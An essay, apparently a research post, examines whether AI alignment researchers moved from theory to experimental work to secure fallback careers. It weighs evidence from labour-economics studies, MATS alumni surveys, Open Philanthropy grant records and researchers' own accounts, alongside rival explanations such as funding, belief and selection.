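Wiswall and Zafar point out that their estimate of risk aversion may be so high because many of their students intended to study the humanities, where the students felt least uncertain about their pay. Students who choose the humanities because they love literature can look risk-averse in a model of this kind. The same problem arises in alignment, because a researcher who chooses experimental work simply for enjoyment will also end up with the safer career.

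A second skill seems to protect people's incomes. In *Do Double Majors Face Less Risk?*, Hanks, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used census survey data on 1.43 million American graduates aged 30 to 65, about a tenth of whom had two majors. For each subject, year and region of birth, they measured how far the pay of people with only that major was above or below what their other characteristics predicted. They then checked how closely the pay of people with two majors followed these differences. Having a second major was associated with a 56% smaller change in pay when a shock hit the first major.

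Having two majors from different broad fields, such as a social science and a natural science, was associated with 64% protection, compared with 36% for two from the same broad field. These estimates depend on how a shock is defined. When Hanks and colleagues used only the subject and year, ignoring region, overall protection fell to 32%. Double majors worked in a wider range of occupations than people who had studied only one of the same two subjects, which may explain the protection. There was only weak evidence that they gained by moving towards whichever of their subjects was doing better.

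Hanks and colleagues don't claim that a second major causes this protection. People with broad interests may have steadier incomes whatever they study. The study also doesn't test whether students take a second major for safety. Average pay was about the same with one major or two, possibly because students who want safety have increased the supply of double majors and held down their pay. But if safety were a strong motive, one might expect more than a tenth of graduates to have two majors, since a second major didn't seem to lower pay. Perhaps the extra coursework puts students off, or perhaps they don't know about the protection, which Hanks and colleagues believe they were the first to measure.

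Silos and Smith (2015), in *Human capital portfolios*, compared the mix of subjects people studied in college with how they later fared in the labour market. Those who had studied a wide mix earned more if they changed occupation, while those who had specialised earned more if they stayed in one type of job. This is the trade-off in Lazear's model. What people studied may not explain the whole difference, since those who change occupation probably differ in other ways from those who don't.

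The comparison with alignment is loose. Choosing experiments over theory doesn't diversify a researcher's skills, because an experimenter can be just as specialised as a theorist, though in work that many employers want. Experimenters also needn't accept lower pay if they stay in alignment, since labs pay their alignment researchers very well. The studies of diversification apply better to people who combine two kinds of work. A theorist who can also run experiments has something like two majors from different fields. Someone who can do both interpretability and evaluations has something more like two majors from the same field, and would be less protected if spending on AI collapsed.

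Insurance should be worth more to an alignment researcher on grants than to most of the graduates in these studies. A bad year for a subject usually cuts a graduate's pay modestly, whereas a refused grant can leave an independent researcher with no income. Hanks and colleagues also excluded people with higher degrees, who do much of the leading work in alignment.

The most direct evidence that people seek safety when they choose a career is still Saks and Shore's finding that wealthier people tend to choose riskier careers, which upbringing could also explain. There is good evidence that people dislike uncertain incomes, and fairly good evidence that a broader education goes with a steadier income. The claim that people choose a specialty as insurance is mostly an inference from these findings.

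### What it takes to move a scientist

Evidence about scientists should apply better to alignment than evidence about students. Students choose among whole fields, usually before they know much about any of them, while scientists have years of training and often strong opinions about which questions matter.

Stern compared job offers made to the same person and found that biologists give up pay for the freedom to publish. Comparing different biologists obscures this discount, because those who impress employers most can get both higher pay and more freedom. Wiswall and Zafar faced the opposite problem, because comparing different students made money look more important than it was. Comparing the salaries of alignment theorists and experimenters without allowing for differences between the people could therefore give an answer that is wrong in either direction.

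Stern's result held when the comparison included only jobs outside universities, but it doesn't apply equally to every scientist. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, found that doctoral students differ widely in how much pay they would give up to be able to publish. The average is therefore a poor guide to a field as small as agent foundations, which could consist almost entirely of people at one extreme.

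The biologists were also choosing between jobs whose pay they knew, so their choices don't show whether a scientist would change research topics to have better fallback job options.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, comes closer to that question. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes invites grant applications on a specific topic. Myers used data on these calls to estimate how much grant money it takes to attract scientists who previously worked on something else. Even a small change of topic required substantial expected funding. In a draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, which the draft called a qualitatively small difference, took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract doesn't repeat that figure, so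 it is best treated as rough.

According to a summary by the American Economic Association, a funding call's similarity to a scientist's earlier work affected whether they applied much more than the amount offered did. Money still attracted some applicants.

The scientists who won these grants didn't change direction permanently either. Myers explained in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) that winners published more than unsuccessful applicants and their papers were closer to the aims of the call, but both differences faded after four to five years. A lasting change might take much larger sums.

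Myers studied research funding, which differs from personal income and even more from a job outside science. If anything, the results show how funders can influence what scientists study, which is a rival explanation for the shift in alignment research. They are relevant to the hedge mainly because they show how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. A scientist who needs a great deal of money to move to a neighbouring topic is unlikely to make a much bigger move just for a somewhat better fallback.

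Alignment researchers may find it easier to change direction than biomedical scientists do. Many biomedical scientists have laboratories and staff suited to a particular line of work, while a theorist needs little more than a computer and may be able to learn a new method in a year. But moving from proofs to experiments is a far bigger change than the ones Myers considered small. Many alignment researchers also live on grants, so a funder's preferences affect them more directly than a call for applications affects a salaried professor. The theorists who left MIRI had strong reasons to learn machine learning, but the three whose careers are easy to follow continued with theory. That fits Myers's results, though one would expect such committed theorists to be the least likely to switch.

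The studies of students and scientists suggest looking for hedging among newcomers. First-year students at MIT could change plans easily and some did, while older students hardly reacted. A new MATS fellow with a month to choose an agenda is in a similar position to those first-year students, while a researcher with five years of publications in agent foundations is more like one of Myers's scientists.

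### The pull of industry on AI research

AI researchers outside alignment have the same potential employers as alignment researchers. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, tracked AI researchers' moves between universities and companies. They found a growing net flow into industry, especially from elite universities to large technology companies. Researchers who worked on deep learning were more likely to move to industry, as were those whose work was more influential.

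This is good evidence that outside options depend on topic, but not that people chose deep learning because of those options. Companies could have hired the people whose work they needed, all of whom had chosen their topics for other reasons. This hiring also removes deep-learning specialists from universities, so on its own it would make academic AI research less concentrated on deep learning. The same happens in alignment when companies hire experimenters away.

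Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) analysed the text of research papers in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* and found that the thematic diversity of AI research had stopped growing. Companies' research covered a narrower range of topics than universities', concentrated more on deep learning and was more influential. Some academics may have moved into the same topics to become more employable. But deep learning was also producing the best results, which gave researchers a good reason to adopt it. Companies could also have influenced academic topics through citations and joint projects. The pattern closely resembles the shift in alignment and has the same competing explanations.

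Both papers predate the recent rise in AI salaries, and no study seems to have measured whether that rise changed what doctoral students work on. A good test, similar to Shu's, would follow students through a sudden jump in industry pay and compare those who had not yet chosen a topic with those a year or two ahead of them. If only the newer students moved towards topics that companies pay for, industry jobs would be a likely cause.

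Even then, some of the students would be preparing for a company job they had wanted from the start. To find the ones who were hedging, researchers would have to ask what job each student had wanted before the jump and look only at those who had hoped to stay in academia. If students in that group with savings or wealthy parents moved less than the others, insurance would be a good explanation. The same comparison would work for alignment fellows, but a cohort of 126 people, few of them theorists, might be too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

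## What alignment researchers say and do about fallback careers

No published survey seems to have asked alignment researchers whether their job prospects outside the field influenced their choice of agenda. The evidence that researchers weigh those prospects is less direct, and comes mainly from career guides, surveys of MATS alumni and what a few people have written about their own decisions. Some of these people clearly worried about security, but most were deciding whether to enter alignment at all or whether to give up a salary. Hardly any describe choosing experiments over theory to have a fallback.

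### What the guides advise

In a list of the career's drawbacks, 80,000 Hours says in brackets that people in technical safety have "lots of backup options". The remark reassures readers that the field is a reasonable bet even though it is hard to enter. An earlier review of the same path gave a PhD in machine learning as the usual first step, and noted that the degree also leads to AI policy, applied AI and earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). Neither the remark nor the review compares experiments with theory.

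In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith recommends choosing between experimental and theoretical research by personal fit. Rogers-Smith has no strong view on which is more valuable, and thinks most people in the field see good work in both. The advice is to look into experiments for readers who might enjoy coding and machine learning, and theory for those who love it and could build a very strong background in mathematics. Rogers-Smith later warns that theory is much riskier, but adds that people who might be good at it could still test it out. One suggested test is to spend roughly 50 hours reading about a topic and another 50 trying to say something new about it, with a grant if necessary.

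The guide also advises people who can't decide between a PhD and a job as a machine-learning engineer. Rogers-Smith suggests that they do research in the meantime, which will look good to engineering employers "as long as you stay away from theory-heavy research topics". These jobs are mostly on alignment teams, so a cautious reader who follows the advice is improving their chances inside the field and isn't hedging in the strict sense. The advice would still steer them away from theory, as hedging would.

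80,000 Hours mentions that would-be theorists could become empirical research leads first. They would then have a marketable skill before taking the risk, like the engineer in the worked model, but they may never move on to theory. Rogers-Smith worries that people who spend a couple of years building skills won't then switch to the most valuable alignment work they could do, because people easily persuade themselves that their current work is helping.

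### Where MATS alumni went

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. One person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities. The remaining fifth were doing something else. For example, one had a postdoc on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time.

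MATS originally gave the capabilities figure as 7%, or five people, and later corrected it. It explained that two of the five hadn't finished the programme before winter 2023–24, so they were outside the survey's scope, and that another two answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Including the two late respondents gives 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers this misleading because several other alumni also answered late.

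The three remaining alumni show how loose the category is. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, another described their work as both alignment and pretraining at Anthropic, and the third was working on startups meant to boost AI safety. Alumni on safety teams at frontier labs generally ticked the alignment box, and only some also ticked the capabilities box. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, discussed the unclear boundary between alignment and capabilities work in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* in January 2026.

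The about 85 alumni who didn't answer matter more to the estimate than the correction does, since people who had left the field had less reason to reply. If one in ten of them worked on capabilities, the true share among all alumni would be about 6%.

Other estimates are higher than 1.4%. The analysis of over 600 fellows from nine programmes estimated that around 30, or 4.5%, were at frontier labs but outside the safety teams. According to a forum comment from someone at MATS, the programme's longer-term records show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. If 80% are in safety, that ratio would mean 10% are in capabilities.

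MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, which it describes as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni. The survey's employer categories also overlap, so it can't show how many people left for capabilities work. MATS had trained 446 fellows when it invited applications for summer 2026, and said then that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. That is close to the 78% from 2024 and the 75% that MATS gives elsewhere, but the definitions may differ, so these figures don't show a trend.

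High retention partly reflects whom MATS selects. In 2023, MATS explained that it made the programme less attractive than comparable ones in industry. It paid much less than its median fellow could have earned from an industry internship, required applicants to engage seriously with questions about AI safety, and advertised mainly where people already cared about the subject. People who simply wanted a career in AI had easier and better-paid ways to start one.

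The median fellow at that time was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and MATS believed most fellows would have ended up working in AI anyway. If so, many of them already had a good fallback when they chose an agenda.

### What alumni say about skills and money

In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which had been $4,800 a month in summer 2023. They may have cared little about money, but their answer also fits Becker's theory, in which trainees accept low pay for general training. A couple of unpaid months would be a good investment if they led to a job at a lab, and people with savings could afford them most easily. Being willing to give up one summer's pay also doesn't show that someone would accept a worse fallback for the rest of their career.

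MATS alumni valued the programme's effect on their CVs. When MATS asked how it had helped them in hiring rounds, 49% mentioned research or technical skills and 38% mentioned "legible career capital", meaning credentials that an employer can easily judge. In the 2025 survey, the two most common answers were skills (32 people) and a stronger CV (30). But a good CV also helps people get alignment jobs, which is what most alumni went on to do.

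Two comments in the 2024 survey come closer to describing a career hedge. In one, an alumnus who was asked about negative effects of MATS replied that they would otherwise have spent more time learning to code. They said coding wouldn't have been useful at ARC, the theory group, but "plausibly it would be useful later", evidently meaning after ARC. They didn't think they had lost much, because without MATS they would probably have spent time on agent foundations later and so done about as much programming overall.

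The other comment is from an alumnus who was about to pause a PhD to join an Anthropic team that works on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. The alumnus first mentioned contributing directly to useful alignment work, then gaining experience of safety research and engineering at a frontier lab, and ended with "Also, build career capital, savings, etc." MATS had asked how alumni were trading off immediate impact against building experience, which makes an answer like this more likely. The alumnus was also choosing between a lab and a PhD, not between experiments and theory, and the savings might make it easier to move into theory later.

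A third alumnus worked on interpretability for almost the opposite of a hedger's reason. They hoped it would get far enough for agent foundations research "to start properly". Any count of agendas would class this person as an experimenter, even though their experiments were meant to support theoretical research.

Job insecurity was a problem for some. One alumnus had spent years applying for any AI safety job that suited their constraints and had found short-term grants too stressful. They were beginning to doubt that they could make much difference, but didn't say whether they had changed their research to become more employable.

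### Theorists and their safety nets

John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* is about the kind of career that a hedger would avoid. Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things and received a first grant in late 2019. Wentworth praises the freedom and the importance of the problems, and never mentions data science as a fallback. But Wentworth already had a marketable trade, which makes theory much less risky in the worked model. The post doesn't show whether this made the decision easier.

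Readers were more open about their worries in the comments under the post. One had a bachelor's degree in AI, had just given notice at work and had about three years of runway, but still thought that trying research felt like "a huge gamble". They were considering an attempt of eight weeks, "Maybe more if I can fall back on research engineering", so as not to have wasted the time completely. (Wentworth thought 12 to 16 weeks more realistic.)

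This reader said they took a fallback into account, but not whether it depended on their research topic. If they could go into research engineering whatever they researched, the fallback would make theory a less risky choice. It would push them toward experiments only if they had to learn engineering skills during the weeks of research.

Another reader, an unhappy academic working on computer security, was still waiting for "social, political, and financial safety nets" before doing anything brave. A third reader, Steve, took up alignment as a hobby in 2019 while working in industry. The Long-Term Future Fund, which Wentworth considered the best source of grants for this kind of work, rejected Steve's application, but another funder offered him a grant a few months later. Steve kept his industry job until the new income was certain, and called this the "extremely-low-risk option".

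All three were deciding whether to live without a salary. Independent research is less secure than a job at a lab, whatever the topic, so this kind of caution favours employment, and it favours experiments mostly because the jobs are in experimental research.

Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, has described wondering whether working on AI safety was financially responsible and what it would mean for a stable career. Once Hobbhahn had a personal grant, these concerns no longer seemed like a big deal. The grant made alignment work more secure without improving the jobs available outside the field.

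Neel Nanda, now an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street in 2020, but decided that this was too risk-averse and spent a year on AI safety internships instead. The first was theoretical, and Nanda now thinks it achieved little. The second, at DeepMind, was empirical. Nanda didn't think it had much impact either, but valued it for teaching "real skills" and making alignment look like a possible career. Nanda describes finding a way to work on safety rather than seeking marketable skills, and someone Jane Street wanted to hire already had an excellent fallback.

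*AI chased me from academia* (2026) is by a physicist who left the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to do theory at ARC. He knew that many physicists had gone to Jane Street or Anthropic for a summer and never come back, but he hesitated because he would no longer be a physicist and because ARC's plan didn't make sense to him. In summer 2025 he guessed how likely each step of the plan was to succeed and multiplied the guesses to get 8.5%. At first he took this as a good reason to give up, but then another visitor pointed out that an 8.5% chance of protecting everyone on Earth from rogue AI was a very big deal.

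He doesn't discuss what he would do if ARC failed. The post encourages readers to apply there, so he had little reason to dwell on the risk, and a physicist with his record may not have needed to worry about finding work. He also thinks theorists now have far more choice within alignment. He names four other organisations with strong teams, including Resolution, and says there were few such options 15 months earlier.

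He had once tried something that looks like a hedge, but toward academia. In 2024 he worked on machine-learning theory that felt a little like alignment research and could still be published as academic papers. The papers weren't received very well in academia, and he considers them useless for alignment.

These accounts come mainly from people who took a risk that paid off. Someone who preferred theory but chose interpretability because it seemed safer, and is now content, has no particular reason to write about it. The lack of such posts is therefore only weak evidence that few people made that choice.

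### When people need the fallback

*I'm leaving AI alignment* is by a researcher who did need a fallback. After leaving, the researcher considered spending three months improving their machine-learning skills, finding an engineering job that used them and returning to alignment later, but noted that this plan came four years too late. Because of the pandemic and their aversion to income risk, they took a software engineering job as soon as they could, and ordinary programming skills were enough to get it. Machine learning might have led to a better job, or back to alignment, but only if they had learned it before the money ran out.

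A job at a frontier lab may also be harder to get than fellows expect. When MATS reviewed its spring 2024 extension, it found that most fellows had been aiming for a frontier lab, but found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded. Many presumably wanted safety jobs, which would not have been a fallback. Even so, a fellow who chose experimental work in the belief that a lab would always hire them might have overestimated the value of the hedge.

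The MATS figures show that most of its alumni did not end up in capabilities work, contrary to what some newcomers have heard about people who train for alignment. The two alumni working on pretraining didn't explain how they came to be there. They may have wanted that work all along, thought they could do more good there, or failed to find a suitable alignment job. Their skills would have served as a hedge only in the last case.

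### Why the number of exits says little

Fallbacks could matter to alignment researchers even though few leave the field, in the same way that insurance can affect a decision without ever being used. A family might buy a house by a river only because they can insure it, and then never have a flood.

In the worked model, the number of people who leave alignment would reveal little about how many had hedged. With an 80% chance of a lasting alignment post, roughly the share of MATS alumni who stay, the better fallback lowers theory's share from 50% to 42%. In a cohort of 100, eight people therefore do experiments because of the fallback. If a fifth of the experimenters later leave alignment, about 12 people leave, fewer than two of whom had hedged. Without hedging, ten experimenters would leave. A survey that fewer than half of alumni answer could not distinguish 12 from 10.

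The small number of alumni who leave alignment isn't evidence that they chose their agendas as a career hedge. Just as few would leave if they cared only about alignment and never thought about fallbacks, or if alignment jobs were easy to get. High retention does make a hedge less valuable, but many people choose an agenda before they know whether they will get into the field.

Capabilities jobs are a poor measure of how many people use their fallback, because an experimenter who goes to an ordinary software company has also used it but wouldn't count among the 1.4%.

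A more useful survey would ask people which agenda they would choose if they had a guaranteed salary for ten years, and compare the answers with what they work on now. The best time to ask would be when they apply for a fellowship, before they have a choice to defend.

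## Belief, funding and other explanations of the shift

The field could have moved toward experiments even if no one was thinking about a fallback career. Researchers may have concluded that experiments were more useful, or gone where the money and jobs were. Theorists may have left because they had produced too few results, and most newcomers may have already been programmers. The more of the shift these causes explain, the less hedging explains, though some of them also give people more reason to hedge.

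### The case for experiments on the merits

Much of the argument for experiments came from Paul Christiano. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of the field by a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, describes Christiano's writings as the main intellectual influence on the community's change of outlook. Christiano considered what would follow if people built "prosaic AGI", which is artificial general intelligence (AI about as versatile as a person) that doesn't require a fundamentally new idea about intelligence. He disagreed with people who thought useful alignment work had to wait until they knew more about what powerful AI would look like, and with those who thought prosaic AGI was probably impossible to align.

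If prosaic AGI is likely, the dangerous systems will be developed from ones that researchers can already train and study, and a failure they find today may well recur. Christiano also expected AI to improve more gradually than Eliezer Yudkowsky did, which would leave time to learn from the mistakes of weaker systems. Ngo now works on agent foundations and has a low opinion of most empirical alignment research, but concedes that both predictions have proved right.

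Ngo objects that a correct forecast doesn't settle which research to do. Engineers might build AGI without understanding intelligence but still need a theory of intelligence to align it. That is a good reason for some people to stay with theory, but it doesn't make leaving theory suspicious.

Progress in AI also gave experimenters something to study. Anthropic's first paper, which Ngo quotes, argued that alignment researchers used to have an excuse for not tackling the problem directly, because no capable general-purpose AI was available to investigate. A researcher in 2015 might have thought experiments on the right system would be more valuable than proofs, but worked on proofs because no such system existed. When large language models appeared, this person would have switched to experiments without changing their mind.

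The best early record of informed opinion on agent foundations is a 2016 review of MIRI's recent work by Open Philanthropy, a funder. It drew on four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. There was a strong consensus that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Reviewers mostly found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion.

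Daniel Dewey, who led the foundation's work on technical safety, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. In 2017 he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of it would significantly help people build aligned AI if researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered this to 10% because he expected methods that learn from human reasoning to make most of it unnecessary. He still wanted some of the work to continue, partly because few other funders would support it.

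None of these people was choosing an agenda as a fallback when they gave their opinion. They weren't entirely disinterested, since two of the four advisers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were working at OpenAI by March 2017. But Open Philanthropy noted that Christiano tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's research, which suggests he wasn't just defending his own approach.

Short timelines strengthen the case for experiments. A reader of Ngo's *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* was cynical about typical safety work at the labs, but argued that if AI will soon be improving itself, how well aligned today's models are matters directly. MIRI's leaders reached a compatible conclusion when they gave up on theory for lack of time.

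### Where the early money went

Ngo blames much of theory's decline on Open Philanthropy, which made its first AI safety grant in 2015. In Ngo's account, its head, Holden Karnofsky, gave larger grants to people with more conventional prestige. MIRI, which had spent years arguing that AI was dangerous, got $500,000 in 2016. The Future of Life Institute had received twice as much the year before, and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley received ten times as much as MIRI. OpenAI got $30 million in 2017.

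These totals match the grant records, but some of the comparisons change when the length and purpose of each grant are considered. Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley centre $5,555,550 over five years, or $1.1 million a year. MIRI's $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date, was for a single year, with a strong chance of renewal. The Berkeley centre therefore received about twice as much per year, though about ten times as much in total. The $1,186,000 in Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* was for research proposals that the institute had gathered from other people rather than for its own research.

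Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is also hard to compare with grants for alignment theory, because the foundation wasn't choosing between theory and alignment experiments. According to its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI, and the foundation was mainly paying for a partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes a larger grant later that year, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason for the grant was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Ngo's figures end with that grant. Open Philanthropy's grants in 2019 (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*) and 2020 added more than $10 million. For comparison, the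 table includes one of the university grants, from Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017).

| Recipient | Awarded | Amount | Years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1,186,000 | – | – |
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 | 1 | $500,000 |
| Berkeley centre | 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 | $1,111,000 |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30,000,000 | 3 | $10,000,000 |
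| Montreal institute | 2017 | $2,400,000 | 4 | $600,000 |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 | $1,250,000 |
| MIRI | 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 | $1,326,000 |
| MIRI | 2020 | $7,703,750 | – | – |

The four grants to MIRI total $14.6 million, about half of what OpenAI received. Not all of MIRI's money went to theory, because MIRI had added a machine-learning agenda in May 2016 and some of the later money was for workshops and internships.

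Ngo also describes the first grant as largely a "participation grant", a payment for the time MIRI had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy gave that as one reason, but wrote that it wouldn't have justified the full amount. Its other reasons included doubt about its assessment and the value of having people in the field who think differently.

Ngo's argument is stronger for the early years. In 2016, the foundation decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. McAleese's model has only twelve people in agent foundations in 2017, so even two or three more would have made the field noticeably larger. But later funding was enough for the number of theorists to grow until 2023, and when MIRI then closed its theory team, it cited a lack of time, not money. Early funding decisions help explain why theory grew slowly,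 but they explain much less about why it later shrank.

Funders' beliefs also influenced who entered the field. Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's early technical grants to come from adding people who understood both machine learning and the risks of AI. Theory was less useful for this because few AI researchers liked it. A small group of people closely linked belief and funding. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Christiano and Amodei, who advised it on technical questions, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. If these advisers were wrong about theory, the same mistake would have affected both the public argument and the grants.

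A sceptical funder also makes hedging more attractive. In the worked model, cutting the chance of a lasting alignment job from 40% to 10% increased the gap between the fallbacks by 50%. Theorists who depended on a single sceptical funder had more reason to worry about what they would do next, so funding may have contributed to the shift partly by making them want a hedge.

### Who stays and who arrives

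John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) offers an explanation that doesn't require researchers to change their minds or think about money. In its example, two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on an alignment problem. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. She learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob chooses debate, a proposal to have AIs argue with each other so that a person can judge their answers. He soon gets modest results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but not whether it will help humanity survive.

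Even a moderate difference in renewal rates could change a field quickly. As a made-up example, suppose 100 people start on problems like Alice's and 100 on problems like Bob's. If 70% of the first group and 90% of the second continue each year, 17 and 59 remain after five years, and the second group's share has risen from 50% to 78%.

The survival route described earlier depended on outside jobs, because marketable skills helped people return to alignment after losing their funding. Bob never loses his funding, so it doesn't matter what anyone outside alignment would pay him. Wentworth doesn't mention fallback careers. He divides problems into easy and hard ones rather than into experiments and theory, and says explicitly that theorists aren't the only people who make headway on hard problems. His account explains a move to experiments only if experiments give visible results sooner. Rogers-Smith's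 remarks about poor feedback in theory suggest that they do.

Jan Kulveit, who works with the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, described a real case in a comment on *What just happened?*. In early 2023 the group saw several fairly obvious ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts. It published nothing about them and went on working on a theory of agents composed of other agents. The group then had trouble keeping people and getting funding. Kulveit thinks it might have grown and become better known had it pursued the other ideas, and points out that nobody gets credit for steps they don't take. (Its funding has improved since.)

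Some of Wentworth's critics think the researchers he accuses of working only on easier problems have their priorities right. In a later review of his post, one wrote that much of this is "correct prioritization by tractability". A problem that nobody can make progress on is a poor use of a career, however important it is. The reviewer added that most work in many fields is poor, and that Wentworth was mainly complaining that other researchers didn't share his taste. Another reviewer found his account insightful. Both sides can agree that selection happened, but they dispute whether it made the field worse. If funders are right to prefer Bob, that also supports belief as an explanation.

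The number of available posts would have a similar effect. In the summer 2026 MATS round, 5.2% of applicants who had selected theory received an offer, against 6.4% of those who had selected the empirical track, so theory was not much harder to enter. These groups overlap, so the true difference could be larger. The shortage of theory posts is more obvious after a fellowship, when an experimenter can apply to several labs and a theorist to a handful of small groups.

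Funders helped create those lab posts. Open Philanthropy expected its partnership with OpenAI, among other benefits, to improve career options for people who wanted to do safety-focused AI research. A newcomer who takes such a post because it is available is not hedging, even if they would rather have done theory.

The mix of skills among newcomers could change the balance even if every newcomer chose purely by fit. Suppose 10% of programmers and 60% of mathematicians choose theory. If half of the newcomers are programmers and the rest are mathematicians, 35% of them choose theory. If 80% are programmers, 20% do. This drop doesn't require anyone to change their mind or be swayed by a better fallback, although pay outside alignment may have influenced what the newcomers chose to study.

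Wentworth thinks recruitment has discouraged work on hard problems in a similar way. He argues that university effective altruism clubs have been the main source of new alignment researchers, and that these clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. In his experience, seeing where to start on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc. One reviewer replied that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows.

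Even MIRI recruited programmers. Open Philanthropy gave it $150,000 for stipends and guidance for programmers and other technical people considering a move into AI safety, with a transition period of three to six months. A good programmer could learn some machine learning in that time but could not become a research mathematician.

### Whether incentives shape belief

All of this treats belief as something separate from incentives. If a good fallback makes a researcher think experiments are more important, then counting that belief against the hedge is a mistake. *What just happened?* has the fullest argument that incentives have distorted beliefs in alignment. Its steps are roughly these:

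1. People can't reliably predict how a line of research will affect the future of AI, so they can find a scenario in which almost any project helps.
2. Money, prestige, closeness to power and the wish to have an impact draw people toward the scenarios that suit them.
3. Alignment researchers seldom challenged such reasoning, above all when it came from powerful people.
4. The arguments that won acceptance therefore reflected people's incentives, and not only the evidence.

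Ngo's best support for the first step is the history of "overhang" arguments. An overhang is unused room for rapid progress, such as a stock of computer chips that a better algorithm could exploit. People argued that speeding up AI now would use up the overhang and so make later progress slower and safer. Different people applied this argument to algorithms, investment and public understanding, each assuming that something else would hold progress back later. Because the argument can justify speeding up almost anything, it is a weak guide to what to do. Most of these examples concern work that made AI more capable, though, and arguments for interpretability over agent foundations may not be as flexible.

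Ngo cites his own experience as evidence for the second step. Money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While there, he took seriously Sam Altman's claim that faster progress would reduce an overhang of computing power, and stopped believing it only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. His account is stronger evidence than guesses about other people, but it comes from one person who now regrets joining.

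Several commenters on the post discussed this step. Wentworth wrote that he could very likely earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, but that he wants to stay alive much more than he wants a few million dollars. Kulveit answered that most people can't keep turning down such rewards in a healthy way. He argued that in practice incentives distort what people believe, and intelligent people merely produce cleverer justifications. Another reader objected that if even one person turns down the money, it can't be true that everyone rationalises. Kulveit replied that everyone probably rationalises to some extent, and that incentives shift even people's unspoken beliefs. He added that he knows only tens of people who can hold Wentworth's attitude sensibly.

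Ngo again has first-hand evidence for the third step. He discovered that he had once strongly downvoted a post critical of the labs, and thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. Kulveit's point about credit helps explain why others stayed silent too.

The fourth step is the least certain because it requires judging other people's motives. Ngo says that safety researchers at three companies called language models a safer route than reinforcement learning and then applied reinforcement learning to them. He takes this as significant evidence that they were insincere, but allows that their original arguments may have been reasonable at the time. He also wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper that sped up AI progress, but withdrew the claim after seeing more evidence. Ngo misjudged Amodei's motives despite having worked at two of these companies, so a reader who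 relies on public statements is unlikely to judge them correctly.

A person can also have a selfish reason to believe something true. Ngo accepts that prosaic AGI was a good prediction, and people who built their careers around it would have been right whatever their motives. Theorists have motives too, since many love the mathematics and have worked on it for years. Ngo, an agent foundations researcher, acknowledges that he could be accused of promoting his own work.

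Even if all four steps are correct, they don't show that people were hedging. The incentives in Ngo's argument come mainly from the job someone has or hopes to get within the field, so a researcher guaranteed a job at OpenAI for life would still feel all of them. He comes closest to describing the hedge in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, which is about the alignment community's efforts to express its ideas in terms that mainstream machine-learning researchers would accept. He writes that working within the dominant set of concepts may seem the "safest" and most reputable bet, and that most of the money and jobs are in the part of the safety community he is criticising. That sounds more like a worry about reputation than about finding work after alignment. One commenter on Ngo's history did mention hedging career bets, but meant doing only work that would seem good under many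 assumptions about AI.

The same process could still operate through a career fallback. Someone who feels safer doing experiments may find the case for experiments a little more convincing, and would then sincerely deny that job security had influenced them. Wentworth describes a similar process that doesn't involve money. A newcomer he calls Carol sees no way to start on a hard problem, turns to an easier one by reflex, and finds a justification afterwards.

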